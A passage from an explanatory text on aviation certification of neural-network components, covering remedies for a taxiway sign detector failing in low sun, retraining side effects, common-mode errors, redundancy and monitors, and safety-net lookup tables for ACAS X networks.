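### Four remedies for the low-sun misses

The team can change the model, the conditions in which it works, the logic that interprets its outputs, or the system around it.

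| Remedy | Benefit in low sun | Main drawback | What to verify again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the data and retrain | Fewer missed images | Any other answer may change | The new model in all conditions, and its implementation |
| Narrow the ODD | Crew know that the alert is unavailable | No alert in 2% of cases | Detection of low sun, the crew indication and the safety assessment |
| Change the confirmation logic | More confirmed signs | More false alerts | The code, the false-alert rate and whole approaches |
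| Add a monitor | Detection of some missed signs | Added complexity and false alarms | The monitor's coverage and its independence from the detector |

Changing the confirmation logic is the easiest option, but it cannot correct a weakness this large. If the logic required four detections instead of six, it would still fail to confirm about 23% of signs in low sun, for an overall failure rate of 0.0045 per sign. Requiring two detections would reduce the overall rate to about 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, still twice the limit. Only a threshold of one would meet the limit, but if the detector mistook another red sign for a No Entry sign in 10% of images, the logic would then falsely confirm 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, of such signs.

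Narrowing the ODD leaves the network unchanged, so the existing test results for other conditions still hold. The aircraft could calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, and tell the crew when the alert is unavailable. This replaces an undetected malfunction with an announced loss of function. But the crew lose the alert when glare also makes the signs hardest for them to see.

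### What retraining can break

Suppose the team adds low-sun images to the training set, retrains the detector and repeats the test. Retraining adjusts parameters that the network uses for every image, so an improvement in low sun can change the answer for a sign in fog. By contrast, deleting the needless multiplication from the altitude program leaves its unrelated lines unchanged.

| Condition | Misses before | Repaired | Newly missed | Misses after |
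|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 120 | 85 | 5 | 40 |
| All other conditions | 680 | 60 | 150 | 770 |
| Total | 800 | 145 | 155 | 810 |

The total miss rate rises from 8.0% to 8.1%, while the rate in low sun falls from 60% to 20%. If the misses are independent within each of the two groups, the probability of an unconfirmed sign is now about 9 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the limit. The new detector is therefore safer despite its higher total miss rate. That conclusion would be wrong if most of the 150 new misses came from a few approaches in fog, because the detector would then have a concentrated weakness in fog in place of the one in low sun.

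Paul and colleagues provide some evidence of such trade-offs, although they did not retrain a model to correct a fault. They used five small existing networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading from simulated runway images. Four had each been trained on a different lighting condition, and the fifth on all four conditions. The table gives a combined squared error for position and heading, so lower values are better.

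| Tested on | Network trained on that condition only | Network trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Night | 21.6 | 15.7 |

The wider training set improved the results at night and worsened them in the other three conditions. Night images make up a quarter of the combined network's test set but contribute about 62% of its total loss, so an overall average would not show that most of the error comes from night images. Paul and colleagues report only one network for each training set, so some of the differences may come from chance in training. The combined error also does not measure how often outputs are unsafe.

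After retraining, the team has to verify robustness, performance in every condition, and the confirmation of whole signs. It also has to check the new parameters on the target hardware, where they may overflow or round differently. The images that prompted the correction can show whether the correction worked, but the team needs new images to estimate the miss rate.

### Why copies of a model share its errors

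A team can correct the weaknesses it has found and design the system to limit the consequences of any it has not found.

Aviation authorities from Brazil, Europe, the United States and Canada describe this approach in the ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. They distinguish error minimisation, which is done through development assurance, from error tolerance, a property of the design that reduces the harm from any remaining error. They expect both, and neither replaces the other. Their report covers development errors that could have catastrophic effects. It does not specifically address machine learning, but its reasoning about shared mistakes also applies to learned components.

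A common-mode error affects several elements that the designers had considered independent. Suppose the designers install two copies of the sign detector and send an alert if either confirms the sign. Each copy fails to confirm 0.0133 of signs because of low sun. The copies give the same answers to the same images, so the pair also fails to confirm 0.0133 of signs. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but that calculation is valid only if the copies fail independently.

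Two different networks may not be enough either. If both miss 60% of images in low sun, each fails to confirm 67% of low-sun signs. Even if their failures were otherwise independent, both would fail on 0.67², or 44%, of those signs. The overall rate would be 0.0089 per sign, still 44 times the limit.

The Certification Management Team therefore wants designers to use diversity to address a particular source of error. Two compilers protect against a compiler error but not a wrong requirement. Similarly, two network architectures do not protect against wrong labels that both networks learned from.

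A better second channel for the sign alert would compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map of No Entry areas, because sunlight affects neither. If this channel missed one sign in a hundred, independently of the detector, the fraction of signs missed by both would be about 0.0133 × 0.01, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The map channel can also fail in its own ways, for example when a temporary sign is not in the database.

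The same comparison could serve as a monitor. When the map places a No Entry area ahead and the detector finds nothing, the monitor could signal the disagreement or switch to the map-based alert as a fallback. The Certification Management Team warns that one development error must not affect both a function and its monitor, including the monitor's response. A monitor trained to recognise bad images on the detector's own training set might not meet this requirement.

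The team also prefers error tolerance at a high level of the system, where it covers more causes. A monitor that checks only for low sun will not catch a sign missed because of fog, whereas the map comparison can reveal a miss from either cause. Each addition can introduce its own errors, so the designers have to assess it too.

Crew action is a limited substitute for correcting an error that could be catastrophic. The crew must notice the problem and respond in time, and designers cannot easily test a response to an error nobody has anticipated.

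### Three cameras on a runway

In a report for the FAA, Paul and colleagues consider a hypothetical aircraft that uses cameras to steer along the runway centreline after touchdown. Wrong outputs from this system could be catastrophic, and they assume level A. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 only goes up to level C, but they aim to test a method of arguing for safety, not to certify a product.

The aircraft has cameras on its nose and both wings. Each camera feeds a separate unit containing a neural network and an input filter. The filter rejects images unlike those in the training data, and the network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

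Paul and colleagues call it "acceptable" behaviour, and not necessarily a failure, when a network gives a wrong answer for an ordinary image that it has not seen before. They still classify any network behaviour that could contribute to a higher-level failure condition as a failure condition of the network itself. This stretches the usual meaning of the term, but it ensures that analysts consider wrong outputs even when they cannot find a mistake that caused them.

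The safety argument then requires a mitigation for each identified condition, either in the learned component or in the equipment that receives its output. For wrong estimates, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

This alarm relies on disagreement, so it misses an error if all three networks give the same wrong estimate. Paul and colleagues do not say that the networks differ, so a weakness at night could affect all of them, although the cameras' different positions might help. The alarm is also delayed. If a cycle lasted a tenth of a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second would travel 60 metres before the alarm.

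The study does not test the three-channel arrangement. Its data come from a flight simulator, with one aircraft type, one runway and a single camera on the right wing. Paul and colleagues describe redundancy as a simple notional example and leave open how to detect a model's failures during operation, how to assign the model a failure probability, and how the filter should recognise an abnormal image.

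### A table of known mistakes

Designers can contain wrong outputs more completely if they can check every input. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built a system that allows this check for simplified versions of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu for drones. A large table gives the right advice for each combination of inputs, such as distance and heading. The researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table, then compared the networks' outputs with it at every grid point.

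A smaller table, called a safety net, stores the input that led to each wrong answer, along with the correct advice. In operation, the system first looks up its current input in the safety net. It uses the stored advice if the input is there and the network's answer if not.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
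| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Together, the networks and the safety net match the original table at every grid point, even if the networks are poor, because a poorer network only makes the safety net larger. Retraining is also easier to verify than for the sign detector. At the speed the researchers measured on a workstation, checking the vertical system's entire grid would take about half an hour, and the new safety net would cover every grid point where retraining had introduced an error.

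The guarantee covers only the grid points. Real distances and speeds fall between these points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the space between the points to future work. The safety net would also reproduce any mistake in the original table, because the researchers used that table both to train the networks and to check them.

The memory saving is also uncertain. Christensen and colleagues compare their simplified systems with a lookup-table version of ACAS X that needs at least 4 GiB but covers more. Their networks only have to select the best advice, so a plain table with one byte per grid point would need about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Both tables are smaller than the versions they built. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, and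 they warn that a full ACAS X would need far more memory.

A safety net would help the sign detector little, because nobody has a complete table of taxiway images and their correct answers. The team could store the 120 low-sun images the detector missed, but the next aircraft to approach one of those signs would film it from a slightly different position, so its image would not match any of them.
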